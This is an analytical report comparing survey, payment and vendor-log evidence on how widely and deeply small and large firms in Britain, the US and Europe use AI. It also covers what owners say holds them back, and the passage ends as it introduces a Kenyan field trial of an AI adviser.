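The British government also runs its own telephone survey. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) covers 3,500 firms with at least five employees, interviewed between February and May 2025. Interviewers asked for the person responsible for technology and checked that this person knew what the business used. Overall, 16% of firms used AI. The rate was 14% among micro firms (the smallest class), 23% among mid-sized firms and 36% among large ones.

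The second round consisted of 3,503 interviews between January and April 2026 (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026). *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the rate of AI use had doubled to 32%, and that 52% of larger firms used AI. The share of firms that considered AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38%.

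The telephone survey and the ONS report similar levels of AI use in 2026, at 32% and 35%, but different rates of growth. The ONS describes a steady increase, which works out at about 8 points a year, while the telephone survey's figure doubled in one year, rising 16 points. That doubling probably exaggerates the growth, because the first telephone survey's figure may have been too low. It was far below the Bennett School's figure of 26% by 2025 for firms with fewer than 50 staff, perhaps because some respondents in early 2025 didn't count a chatbot as a technology that the business used.

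AI use varies more with firm size in the European Union. Eurostat's figures for 2025 show 20% of firms with 10 or more employees using AI, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The rate was 17% for firms with 10 to 49 employees, 30% for those with 50 to 249 and 55% for larger ones. The OECD's averages for the same year are close, at about 17% of small firms and 52% of large ones, but they draw heavily on the same European surveys, so they aren't much of an independent check.

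Large European firms therefore report using AI at least as much as large British and American ones, while small European firms seem to use it less. But the EU figures are several months older, and British and American rates were rising by 7 or 8 percentage points a year, so the difference in timing explains a good part of the gap among small firms.

### How much adopters use AI

Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of AI-using firms used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed in the BTOS supplement. The most common function was sales and marketing, at 52% of AI-using firms, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and IT at 41%. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% used it for writing or editing, and about half used it for finding information.

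The number of business functions in which a firm uses AI is harder to interpret for small firms. A café with six staff has no research department and hardly any human resources function. If it uses AI for marketing, bookkeeping and customer messages, it would count as a narrow user, even though those tasks make up much of its office work.

The ONS counts technologies instead of functions. The average AI-using firm with 10 or more employees used about 1.4 of the listed technologies in September 2023 and about 1.6 in June 2026. The ONS calls adoption relatively shallow and infers that AI has probably not transformed most of these firms.

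That small increase could hide a larger one among early adopters, because newcomers may have held the average down. Two-thirds of the firms using AI in June 2026 had started since September 2023. Suppose these newcomers use 1.4 technologies each, as the early adopters did at first, and that no early adopter has stopped using AI. The early adopters would then have to average about 2.0 for the overall figure to reach 1.6. The ONS doesn't publish the breakdown needed to test this.

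In June 2026 the ONS also asked AI-using firms how extensively they used it. Small firms came out ahead: 17% of users with 0 to 9 employees reported extensive use, compared with 9% of users with 250 or more. Multiplying by the adoption rates gives the share of all firms that use AI extensively:

| Employees | Use AI | Users reporting extensive use | All firms using AI extensively |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
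| 0–9 | 28% | 17% | 4.8% |
| 250 or more | 49% | 9% | 4.4% |

On this measure the size gap disappears. This result calls for caution because the question is new and firms decide for themselves what "extensively" means. A three-person firm might call its use extensive because of one enthusiastic owner, while a bank with thousands of daily users might call its own patchy. Large firms were also much more likely to say they weren't sure. Still, the result fits the idea that small firms find it harder to start using AI than to spread it through the business.

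### Why executives report higher rates

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates of any careful academic survey. It draws on a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through central banks' regular business panels. The share of firms using AI was 78% in the US, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The US, British and German rates are weighted by employment.

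Weighting explains only part of the gap between 78% and the BTOS rate. The table estimates how much by applying the BTOS rates by firm size for early May 2026 to Allen's distribution of US firms and employment. It uses 19% for all firms with fewer than 50 employees and 25% for firms with 50 to 99. The 25% is an assumption, because the Census Bureau's May article doesn't give a rate for that group.

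| Employees | Use AI | Share of firms | Points added, firm-weighted | Share of employment | Points added, employment-weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–49 | 19% | 95% | 18.1 | 26.6% | 5.1 |
| 50–99 | 25% | 2.6% | 0.7 | 7.6% | 1.9 |
| 100–249 | 32% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 9.7% | 3.1 |
| 250 or more | 37% | 0.9% | 0.3 | 56.2% | 20.8 |
| All firms | | | about 20% | | about 31% |

Weighting firms by employment raises the AI use rate from 20% to 31%. Bonney and colleagues had the individual responses, so they could weight each firm by its actual size. They got almost the same result for the winter of 2025–26, when 18% of firms used AI, or 32% weighted by employment.

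Even if every firm with 250 or more employees used AI and rates in the other size classes stayed the same, the employment-weighted rate would be only 66%, so small and medium firms must be answering the two surveys differently too.

The executive survey's two US averages, 69.4% weighted by firm and 78% weighted by employment, give a rough idea of how much AI use differs by firm size. Allen found similar rates in the two smallest size classes. If all firms with fewer than 100 employees share one rate, and firms with 100 to 249 are halfway between them and the largest firms, the two averages imply rates of about 56% for firms with fewer than 100 employees and 92% for those with 250 or more. The method is crude, but it suggests that executives of small firms report about three times the rate that small firms report to the Census Bureau.

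Some of this must be due to how the questions are worded. The BTOS asks a yes-or-no question about the past two weeks. Yotzov and colleagues asked "Which of the following artificial intelligence technologies, if any, does your business currently use?" with a checklist that included text generation, visual content creation, machine learning for data, robotics and autonomous vehicles. A list reminds people of things they had forgotten or hadn't thought of as AI. Respondents can also count a tool they last opened a month ago as one they "currently" use. Allen adds that firms familiar with the older BTOS wording may still think the Bureau is only interested in substantial use.

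The British figures suggest that the list isn't the main explanation. The ONS also has firms tick technologies from a list, with nearly identical categories. But it found that 35% of firms with 10 or more employees, and 49% of those with 250 or more, used AI in June 2026, while the Bank of England's panel had already reached 71% in the winter. Weighting and the missing finance sector explain part of the difference. But employment weights could push the ONS average above 49% only if the very biggest firms used AI much more than other firms with 250 or more employees.

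The remaining factors are who answers the surveys and which firms they work for. In the US and British panels, staff recruit executives by telephone, confirm their identity and don't pay them. In Britain, over 90% of respondents are chief executives, finance directors or other senior managers. Yotzov and colleagues argue that these people know their own firms best, and show that the panels' sales and employment figures closely track national statistics over a decade.

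This is good evidence that the executives report their sales accurately. It is weaker evidence about AI use, because a panel could match national sales growth and still contain too many well-run, outward-looking firms. An executive who agrees to answer a central bank's questions every month without pay is probably not typical of small-firm executives. Allen also points out that senior leaders may now feel some pressure to say they use AI, because investors and boards expect it.

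BTOS respondents may know less than the executives about what goes on in their firms. About 10% to 11% say they don't know whether their business uses AI. If all of those businesses did, the December 2025 rate would rise from 18% to about 29%, still far below the executives' figure.

Firm size has a similar effect in the executive survey, although the overall rate of AI use is much higher. Among British firms, a tenfold increase in employment goes with a rate about 7 percentage points higher. The executives report using AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In a typical week, 28% don't use it at all, and only 7% use it for more than five hours.

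### Staff use that employers don't report

Workers report more AI use than their employers do. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly poll of individuals across the US, about 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work in November 2025, almost 10 percentage points more than a year before, according to Allen. Only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. In Britain, the ONS found that 55% of working people used AI for work or education in mid-2026, compared with 35% of firms with 10 or more employees.

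Large firms employ most people, so 41% of workers can use AI when 18% of firms do. But the employment-weighted BTOS figure should be higher than the worker figure, and it is only 32%. Even if every employee at the firms that reported using AI used it personally, at least another 9% of all workers would have to be using AI at employers that reported no use.

The hidden share is probably much larger, because many staff at firms that have adopted AI don't use it themselves. In the 2025 British telephone survey, an average of 30% of staff at adopting firms used it. The comparison is slightly unfair to the BTOS, because the worker survey also includes teachers, civil servants and the self-employed, whom the BTOS doesn't cover.

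The BTOS supplement asked about this more directly. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, more than the 18% that used AI in a business function. Some firms had staff who used AI without any formal adoption, and others had adopted it in some function without reporting that workers used it for tasks. Weighted by employment, the 23% becomes 41%, the same figure as in the worker survey. Both figures could be right only if everyone used AI at every firm where anyone did, so respondents to the firm survey must still be missing some of their colleagues' use.

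This kind of undercount probably affects large firms more than small ones. The owner of a five-person firm usually knows who uses ChatGPT, but someone answering a survey from the accounts department of a 2,000-person company can't know. If surveys counted all staff use, the gap between large and small firms would probably be wider than the official figures show. The government telephone survey also misses use that employers don't know about, as DSIT acknowledges.

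### Polls by trade bodies, banks and software companies

Rates of AI use vary widely across polls of small businesses, and most are far above the official rates. In Britain, the British Chambers of Commerce found 54% of firms using AI in early 2026, up from 35% in 2025 and 25% in 2024 (Institute for Social and Economic Research, *Major jump in tech adoption*). Ingham cites a 47% rate for small businesses from the insurance company Simply Business. In the US, *Goldman Sachs says small businesses are embracing AI* (Bove, 2026) reports that over three-quarters of the small business owners in a Goldman Sachs poll used AI, and that the US Chamber of Commerce had found 58% using generative AI in 2025.

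The highest figure comes from Intuit, the vendor of QuickBooks accounting software. Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026) reports that 88% of the British small businesses Intuit surveyed used AI regularly in late 2026, up from 68% in October 2025.

Two 2026 polls of British small businesses put regular AI use at 21% and 88%. The 21% comes from a poll of 1,320 micro and small businesses, reported in SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI*. Both polls asked about regular use, so different wording can't explain the gap very well, and they must have reached very different businesses.

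Goldman Sachs polled 1,256 people in its own training programme for small business owners. They had chosen to learn how to run a business better, and presumably many had heard about AI in the programme. The Chambers of Commerce received 668 responses to an online questionnaire, 94% of them from firms with fewer than 250 staff. Companies that join a chamber and answer its questionnaires are likely to be better connected than the average firm.

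A little self-selection is enough to produce figures like these. If 30% of small firms use AI, and users are three times as likely as non-users to answer a poll about it, the poll would show 56% adoption. For example, if 1,000 firms were contacted and 90 of the 300 users and 70 of the 700 non-users answered, users would make up 90 of the 160 responses.

A poll that recruits in the same way each year can still show the direction of change, because the bias may stay about the same. The Chambers' rate rose by 19 points in a year, and the other British sources also show an increase. The size of the increase is less reliable, because AI users may become keener to talk about AI as the topic grows more popular, which would increase the bias.

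The same polls give much lower figures for deep use. Only 14% of the Goldman Sachs participants had embedded AI across their core operations. In the British poll that found 21% using AI regularly, 6% had embedded it in daily work across the business. About one in ten of the small and medium firms in the Chambers' research used AI systems built for their own needs. Official British sources give similar figures. About 5% of the smallest firms used AI extensively, and 14% of firms in the 2026 telephone survey rated it as highly or critically important to their operations.

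These questions are worded differently, and some of the samples are unrepresentative, but the answers all fall between about 5% and 14%, while rates for any use or regular use range from about 20% to 88%. Owners who had signed up for Goldman Sachs's training were about four times as likely as the typical American small firm to say they used AI, but even most of them had not built their businesses around it.

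## What payment and usage records show

Survey answers depend on what respondents know and what they count as AI. Bank and card records show whether a firm paid for AI, and AI vendors' records show how much their customers use it. Small firms' adoption rates in these records fall in the same broad range as in the official surveys. The records also show that use is unequal. A typical small US firm that pays for AI spends about $30 a month, while a few companies spend thousands of dollars per employee.

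### What leaves a record and what doesn't

Payment records miss a lot of AI use. A firm pays nothing when its staff use free chatbots or their own accounts for work. Many firms also get AI inside software they buy for other reasons. The Information reported that Google had started including its Gemini chatbot in its Workspace office software and slightly raised the base price, and that Microsoft gave business users some features of its Copilot chatbot for free. If a firm then cancels its ChatGPT subscription, it drops out of the count of AI buyers, though it may use AI as much as before.

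Vendors' logs record use directly, but only among their own customers. Yin and Ogut (2026) tested how much this matters for chatbot-log estimates of AI's effects on occupations. Swapping one platform's data for another's changed the estimated effect on employment by a factor of 1.9. One vendor's consumer and business data gave estimated effects in opposite directions. Reweighting the users to match the US workforce shrank the estimates by 42% to 93%. Yin and Ogut study jobs rather than firms, but generalising about firms from one vendor's customers carries the same risk.

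### Bank records of 4.6 million small firms

The largest payment study of small firms is the JPMorganChase Institute's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026). Researchers searched the transactions of 4.6 million US businesses that had Chase business accounts between 2019 and 2025 for payments to more than 500 AI services. The study sets no limit on the number of employees, but it leaves out firms with more than three accounts or three locations. Its adoption rates imply that nearly four-fifths of the firms had no employees.

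The study counts a firm as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service:

| Date | Share of firms that had ever paid for AI |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 | 1.7% |
| 2022 | 4.5% |
| Start of 2023 | 5.2% |
| End of 2023 | 8.3% |
| End of 2024 | 11.6% |
| End of 2025 | 17.7% |

The study dates the 5.2% figure only to "2023", but it must be from the start of that year because it matches the January rates for firms with and without employees.

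Counting every firm that has ever paid for an AI tool overstates current use. A shop that bought one month of an AI marketing tool in 2021 still counts as an adopter in 2025. Suppose 6% of firms pay for the first time in each of three years, and half of each group soon stops. After three years, 18% of firms count as adopters, but only 9% are still paying.

The JPMorganChase Institute notes that its 17.7% is close to the BTOS rate of 17.8% for the same period. The match is mostly a coincidence, since the BTOS covers only employers and only their AI use in the past two weeks. Among Chase customers, 26.1% of those with employees had ever paid for AI, compared with 15.3% of those without. The 26.1% is higher than the 17.8% of employers who told the Census Bureau they were using AI, presumably partly because some had stopped. The bank's definition is also broad, since it counts every payment to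 a listed company as a payment for AI, and the list includes companies that have merely invested heavily in AI.

The gap in AI adoption rates between firms with and without employees widened from 5.6 percentage points in January 2023 to 10.8 in December 2025, while the ratio of the two rates fell from 2.4 to 1.7. The rate for firms without employees was 15.3% in December 2025. If the rate for firms with employees rose in step with the overall rate, it passed that level in the spring of 2024, which would put firms without employees about a year and a half behind.

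Having employees seems to matter more for AI adoption than having higher revenue. Overall, 22.5% of firms with revenue above $250,000 had adopted AI, compared with 15.1% of those below that level. But among firms with employees, those below $250,000 were slightly ahead, at 27.6% against about 25%. The researchers suggest that sole traders who do every job in the business have no time to set up new tools. Industry matters more than either staff or revenue. Adoption ranged from 39.3% in the information sector to 5.4% in transport and warehousing, with professional services at 30.3% and construction at 8.9%.

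The study's most quoted finding is about new firms. Businesses founded in 2019 took 77 months to reach 10% adoption, while those founded in 2025 took about six. The researchers call this unusually rapid diffusion. The dates suggest a simpler reading:

| Founded | Months to 10% adoption | Date reached, counting from January of the founding year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 77 | June 2025 |
| 2020 | 62 | March 2025 |
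| 2021 | 51 | April 2025 |
| 2022 | 37 | February 2025 |
| 2023 | 23 | December 2024 |
| 2024 | 15 | April 2025 |
| 2025 | 6 | July 2025 |

All seven groups reached that point within about seven months of each other. Measuring from when each firm opened makes the dates somewhat later, but they stay close together. The 2019 firms took 77 months mainly because cheap, general-purpose AI tools didn't exist for the first four years. By mid-2025, they were about as likely to have paid for AI as firms that had just opened. But the share of firms that had AI when they began operating rose from 1.2% in the 2019 group to 6.5% in the 2025 group.

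### Why median spending fell

The median small business paying for AI spent about $80 a month in 2022 and about $30 in 2025. At the 75th percentile, spending fell from about $230 to $90. Firms that had first paid in 2019 raised their median spending from about $50 a month to about $90, so the overall decline doesn't necessarily mean that firms were losing interest.

The explanation is a composition effect, meaning the average changed because the group changed. For example, if five firms spend $60, $70, $80, $90 and $100 a month, their median is $80. If each then raises its spending by 10% and ten new firms join at $25 a month, the median falls to $25, even though every original firm spends more and total spending is up by over 70%.

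Something similar happened among Chase customers, because chatbot subscriptions at $20 to $30 a month brought in firms that would not have bought the older, more expensive tools. The share of paying firms that spent $40 a month or less rose from 38% in 2019 to 63% in 2025, while the share that spent over $150 fell from 22% to 16%. But firms spending over $150 became more common among small firms as a whole. At most 1.7% of all small firms were paying in 2019, so no more than 0.4% spent that much. In 2025, the share would be 1.4% even if only half of that year's adopters were still paying.

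The JPMorganChase Institute describes a two-tier market in which early adopters increase their spending while recent adopters' spending stays fairly flat. Its figures don't really support the claim about recent adopters. Median monthly spending among firms that started in 2024 rose from $20 to $29 in a year, while among 2019 adopters it rose by less than $7 a year on average. However, one year is a short record, and the median in both groups could have risen because the lightest users stopped paying.

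Payment also became more regular. A firm counts as a consistent user if it paid in at least half of the months observed or was among the top tenth of spenders that year. Consistent users rose from about 55% of all users in 2022–23 to about 64% in 2025. Part of this was a recovery, since their share had been at least 60% before 2022.

Among firms that paid for generative AI, the share making at least 12 payments in a year rose from 4% to 30%. This measure probably understates regular use, because a firm that first subscribes in March can't make 12 monthly payments by December. The share of paying firms using a single AI service fell from 89% in 2019 to 72% in 2025, while the share using three or more rose from under 1% to 9%.

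Small firms were therefore using AI more intensively, but from a very low base. A budget of $30 a month buys one entry-level chatbot subscription.

### Company cards in the US and Britain

The Chase data stop at the end of 2025. More recent figures come from Ramp, a US company that sells corporate cards and bill-payment software. Its index covers over 85,000 businesses and counts a firm as an adopter only if it paid for AI in the month in question, so it measures current use. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, put adoption at 56.8% in October 2026. Ramp (2026) breaks down the September rate by size of firm:

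| Size of firm | Paid for AI in September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Small | 50.0% |
| Medium | 62.5% |
| Large | 65.7% |

Ramp classifies firms by size using its own models of revenue and headcount, so "small" here doesn't mean fewer than 50 employees. As in the Chase data, industry matters more than size. Adoption rates ranged from 33.0% in accommodation and food to 79.9% in the information sector.

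Ramp's rate is more than twice the BTOS rate, even though paying for AI is a stricter test than using it. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* attributes the gap to the Bureau's old question, which asked about producing goods and services. The official rate jumped after the Bureau changed the question, which suggests that this explanation was partly right. But the remaining gap must come mostly from which firms use Ramp. Ramp says its typical customer is larger, faster-growing and quicker to adopt technology than most US firms. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has added Ramp's series to its public database, and the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI. That is true only of Ramp's customers, though the post refers readers to notes on how closely the index reflects US businesses.

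Ramp's economists argue that the company's customers show where other businesses are heading. That may be true of which tools firms will buy, but it is less convincing for how many firms will buy them, because a restaurant may never need what a software company needs. Even among Ramp's customers, the share paying for AI rose by 12.1 percentage points in the year to September, and at that pace it would take more than three years to reach 100%. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* said in June 2026 that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%", but by late summer Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* was reporting that growth in adoption had slowed.

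British card data better represent ordinary small firms. Capital on Tap, which issues credit cards to small businesses, found that 1.1% of its British cardholders paid an AI provider in the first quarter of 2023 and 12.8% did in the second quarter of 2026. Most of the increase came after the start of 2025, when the share was one in twenty, according to Hunt (2026), *Anthropic subscriptions overtake OpenAI in the UK, fresh data suggests*.

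The 12.8% is less than half the 28% of firms with 0 to 9 employees that told the ONS they used AI in June 2026. Some of the gap may come from firms that pay with another card or by bank transfer, and firms that borrow on a business credit card aren't a random sample. But free tools and AI inside other software probably account for much of the gap. Many of these firms might not pay for AI if it cost much more. Capital on Tap's chief executive told Hunt that adoption could triple, but wondered what would happen if a £25 subscription rose to £100.

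The British data also show how quickly a single vendor's records can become unrepresentative. OpenAI's share of these firms' spending on AI companies fell from 70% in the second quarter of 2025 to 27% in the three months to July 2026, while Anthropic's rose from 8% to 54%.

### Large companies on ChatGPT Enterprise

This matters for the most detailed study of use inside firms, OpenAI's own research on ChatGPT Enterprise, because it covers only one vendor's product. Besides measuring the sevenfold growth in tokens, Chatterji and colleagues compared US public companies that had adopted the product with those that hadn't. The figures are medians for 2024:

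| | Adopters | Non-adopters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million |
| Research and development spending | $113 million | $10 million |

Size alone would produce much of this pattern, so the researchers also looked at investment per employee. They added up each company's past spending on research, and its past spending on selling and administration as a rough proxy for investment in how the company is organised. Companies that had accumulated more of either by 2021 were more likely to adopt later. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so its adoption can't have caused the earlier spending. But when the researchers excluded technology and research-heavy sectors, the link with selling and administration weakened and was no longer statistically significant.

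Adoption was most common among companies in the top 5% for revenue within their industry, which were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt. Among adopters, however, larger companies used the product less per employee. This fits the ONS finding that small British firms that use AI are more likely than large ones to call their use extensive.

Chatterji and colleagues warn that their results don't show how adoption varies among small private firms or startups. Even the "non-adopters" in the table had a median of 424 employees. The study also excludes use of rival products and personal accounts, so a company that used only Anthropic's models would count as a non-adopter.

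Tokens are also an imperfect measure of depth, because a model that writes longer answers produces more tokens without anyone getting more work done. Use accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of customers, regardless of when they had joined. The researchers infer that something beyond the normal learning that follows adoption was responsible. That could be better models, or models that write longer answers. The sevenfold growth is good evidence that large customers' use deepened quickly, but it doesn't mean they did seven times as much work with AI.

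### When depth grows faster than adoption

Total use can grow because more firms use AI or because each firm uses more of it. The British card data and the ChatGPT Enterprise data make it possible to roughly separate the two. AI's share of the British firms' card spending rose almost 30-fold, while the share of firms paying for AI rose about 12-fold. If the paying firms' other card spending is typical, AI spending per paying firm rose about 2.6-fold.

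| | Total growth | From more firms | From more use per firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British small firms, early 2023 to mid-2026 (share of card spending) | almost 30-fold | 12-fold | 2.6-fold |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, June 2025 to March 2026 (tokens) | 7-fold | 1.8-fold | 4-fold |

Most of the growth in British small firms' spending on AI came from new adopters, while most of the growth in token use among OpenAI's large customers came from heavier use per customer. The comparison is loose because spending and tokens are different measures, and because the British data start when hardly any small firms paid for AI. But the difference is large, and it fits the Chase data, in which adoption more than tripled in three years while the typical new adopter bought a single subscription.

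The adoption rate is an even weaker guide to total use when a few firms use far more than the rest. In October 2026, according to Kharazian, the top 1% of Ramp's AI-buying customers spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month, the top 10% spent $801, and the median firm spent $16.32. If, among 1,000 paying firms of equal size, ten spent $10,200 per employee, 90 spent $800 and 900 spent $16, doubling the number of firms in the lowest-spending group would raise total spending by about 8%, the same as a 14% rise in spending at the top ten.

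The top 1% of firms on Ramp spent about 12% more per employee on AI in September than in August, and 9% more in October than in September. The number of adopters grew by only 1% to 2% a month. The monthly spending increases are uncertain because Ramp revises its figures as late transactions arrive. It first put the August figure for the top 1% at $7,205 and later at $8,568, a revision larger than either monthly rise. Total AI spending on Ramp rose only 1.65% in October, so the growth among the top 1% may not have been typical even of heavy users.

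Spending understates growth in AI use when prices fall. Among customers that track their token use through Ramp, spending rose by 8.9% over the four weeks to late October, while the number of tokens rose by 37.1%.

Small firms can be heavy users of AI. According to TechInformed's account of Ramp's summer report, venture-backed and small firms lead in spending. The median is $76 per employee per month at venture-backed companies, compared with $7 at those owned by private equity. Any lead small firms have is partly due to their small headcount, since one $20 subscription is $20 per employee in a firm of one and 20 cents per employee in a firm of 100.

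The type of work seems to matter more than the number of staff. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer service's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. A café or a plumber has no engineering team and may have no one who works only on customer service, so most small firms do little of the work in which heavy AI use has developed so far.

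Payments to AI companies also show uneven growth. The payments company Stripe tracks the revenue of nearly 20,000 businesses that sell AI products. Tedeschi (2026), in *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, found that their combined revenue rose 103% in the year to early November, while the median seller's rose 41%. Overall growth had slowed from an annual rate of 140% a few months earlier to about 80% in the latest 13 weeks. These payments come from consumers and firms worldwide, so they are only indirect evidence of business adoption.

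Even heavy use still seems to depend on people's working hours. Kharazian and Stevens (2026) found in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that businesses' token use, like their card spending, is steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends. Weekend use isn't rising, as it should be if AI agents were doing a growing share of the work without human direction. The weekly pattern can't rule out agents that run overnight on weekdays, but it suggests that staff still start and supervise most of the work. An owner with no spare hours can't easily become a heavy user, even if tokens are cheap.

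## What holds small firms back: barrier studies and field experiments

Small firms that don't use AI seldom give its price as the reason. In British and American surveys, they are much more likely to say they have no use for it. The few field experiments so far also suggest that working out what to do with the tools is harder than paying for them.

### Why starting costs weigh more on small firms

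A subscription costs about the same per worker in a firm of any size, but getting started takes more time per worker in a small firm. Someone has to find a task that AI does well, learn to use the tool, decide how to check its output and rearrange the work around it. Much of this takes nearly as long for a firm of 10 people as for one of 100.

A firm that wants its money back within a year should adopt if

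n × (g − s) ≥ F

where n is the number of workers, g is the yearly gain per worker, s is the yearly subscription per worker and F is the one-off cost of starting.

Suppose the tool is worth $1,000 a year per worker and costs $20 a month per worker, or $240 a year. Getting started takes 300 hours of staff time, which costs $15,000 at $50 an hour. After paying for the tool, a 10-person firm gains $7,600 in the first year, about half of what it spent on getting started. A 1,000-person firm gains $760,000. Its starting costs would be higher because it has more departments and systems, but its first-year gain would still exceed them unless they were over 50 times the small firm's.

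The table shows what happens when one of the costs falls.

| Change | Smallest firm that recovers its costs in a year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 20 workers |
| Subscription halved | 18 workers |
| Subscription free | 15 workers |
| Starting cost halved | 10 workers |
| Starting cost cut by 90% | 2 workers |

The 10-person firm wouldn't adopt even if the subscription were free, because its gain would rise only to $10,000. It would adopt if the starting cost were halved, though only just. These numbers are invented, and a more patient owner would adopt sooner. Over two years, the firm would just recover its costs without any change in price.

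The gain per worker also depends on how long checking takes, since each task's output has to be checked. *Management as AI superpower*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, gives an example using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models, which matched or beat human experts 72% of the time. Someone who hands over every seven-hour task, spends an hour evaluating each answer and redoes the failures saves about three hours per task on average. Without prompting or evaluation, the saving would be about five hours, so those steps must take about two. If they always took two hours, tasks shorter than about three hours wouldn't be worth handing over. Newer models fail less often and short answers are quicker to check, but the example shows why a firm with many small, varied tasks may gain less than one with a few long ones.

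JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* gives price a larger role, attributing the rapid spread of AI among the bank's small-business customers to falling costs, though it adds that gaps in skills and trust remain. Median spending among paying firms fell by about $600 a year. But the cheap chatbots behind that fall were also much easier to start using than older AI tools, because anyone who could type a question could try one. The bank's records can't separate the effect of the lower price from that of the easier start.

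### What owners say stops them

The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (2026) covers US firms with 1 to 499 employees. In autumn 2025, a third of them neither used AI nor planned to within a year, and the Banks asked those firms why. In a telephone survey earlier in 2025, DSIT asked all British respondents what was preventing them from adopting AI, or had prevented them in the past.

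| Reason | US firms with no plans to use AI | All British firms surveyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No use for it | 56% | 71% |
| Lack of know-how | 13% | 60% |
| Lack of suitable tools | 19% | 48% |
| Cost | 13% | 23% |
| Ethical concerns | 16% | 22% |

The American and British categories match only roughly. On know-how, the American survey offered "too difficult or confusing", while the British one offered limited skills, expertise or knowledge, which is much easier to agree with. The British option on tools was about platforms for developing AI models, which most small firms don't need. Still, lack of a use ranks first in both countries, and cost ranks well below it. In the US, 30% said they preferred not to use AI.

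About 44% of all firms in DSIT's data saw the lack of a use for AI as a significant barrier, compared with 36% for lack of skills, 18% for ethical concerns and 17% for cost. These estimates come from multiplying the share of firms that named each barrier by the share of those firms that called it significant. DSIT's summary lists ethical concerns as the most significant barrier because it uses only the second share, which was 80% for ethical concerns, 76% for cost and 62% for lack of a use.

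Spending figures from the same survey also suggest that price isn't the main obstacle. Over a quarter of the British firms using AI spent nothing on it in 2024. Among firms that named cost as a barrier, 90% of large firms called it significant, compared with 72% of the smallest. If subscriptions were too expensive for small firms, we would expect the opposite. Large firms may have had more expensive projects in mind, since they were about twice as likely as firms in general to plan their own AI systems.

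Firms seem to struggle first with setting AI up and later with checking its output. Among US firms that planned to start using AI, 54% had trouble finding tools or adapting them to the business, 37% were short of time for implementation or training, and 25% had problems with accuracy. Among those already using it, accuracy was the most common problem, at 46%, and only 25% mentioned time.

Counts of barriers are hard to compare between firms. In June 2026, 41% of British firms with 10 or more employees told the ONS that nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the past three months. Firms with 100 to 249 employees were the most likely to report lack of expertise as a barrier, at about 18%, while between 7% and 14% of firms reported cost, depending on their size. The smallest firms probably don't have more expertise than mid-sized ones, but a firm that only drafts emails with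 a chatbot may never notice what it doesn't know, whereas one that tries to connect AI to its stock system soon finds out.

The free-text answers that Sanchez-Moyano and colleagues studied show how the obstacles overlap. One owner wrote, "I don't know how, and there is nobody to teach me." Another had no free time to explore AI, and a third lacked the time or money to develop a way to use it. Many respondents called AI too expensive, although free versions of many tools exist. The researchers couldn't tell whether these owners didn't know about the free versions or had found them inadequate.

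### When "not applicable" is the right answer

An owner who says AI doesn't apply to their business may be right. One respondent said, "We make cheeseburgers," and another taught hands-on sewing workshops. If most of the work is manual and the paperwork takes an hour a week, the gain per worker is too small to justify much effort.

Firms may also say they have no use for AI because they don't know what it can do. One restaurant told the San Francisco Fed's researchers that it had no use for AI because it was a restaurant, while another was using AI for marketing and menu ideas. The researchers couldn't tell whether owners had tried AI before rejecting it or were unaware of its uses, but they suspected that both were common.

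An owner can also be wrong about AI but right not to investigate. Suppose looking into it properly would take $2,000 of the owner's time, with a 20% chance of finding a use worth $5,000. The expected gain is $1,000, which is less than the cost of looking, so the owner shouldn't bother. One in five such owners would be missing something valuable, but none could know that without investigating.

The share of British firms that saw AI as irrelevant to them fell by 13 percentage points between the government's 2025 and 2026 surveys. The businesses themselves can't have changed much in a year, so either the tools had become more useful or many owners had underrated them. DSIT's follow-up interviews in 2025 had already suggested that "not relevant" often meant not relevant yet. Most interviewees who had no plans to use AI still thought its adoption in their industry was inevitable, and very few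 thought it would never have a role in their business.

The best evidence that firms overlook ways to use AI comes from a field experiment on 515 high-growth start-ups. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, gave some of the firms information about how other companies had reorganised production around AI. These firms found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, mostly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to acquire paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue.

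The revenue result probably doesn't describe the typical firm. The gains were largest at or above the 90th percentile, so a few very successful firms may account for much of the difference. The increase in uses is more relevant here because it shows that even ambitious young companies hadn't worked out where AI could help them, and that examples from other firms were enough to start them looking. Established small firms may overlook an even larger share of the possible uses, though a plumber has fewer possible uses than a software start-up does.

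### The Kenyan adviser trial

If small firms mainly lack know-how, a free AI adviser might supply it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested this in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024) with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, recruited through Facebook advertisements from May 2023. The median participant was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. The businesses included poultry farms, fast-food outlets and internet shops, and most made a monthly profit of about $15 to $340.

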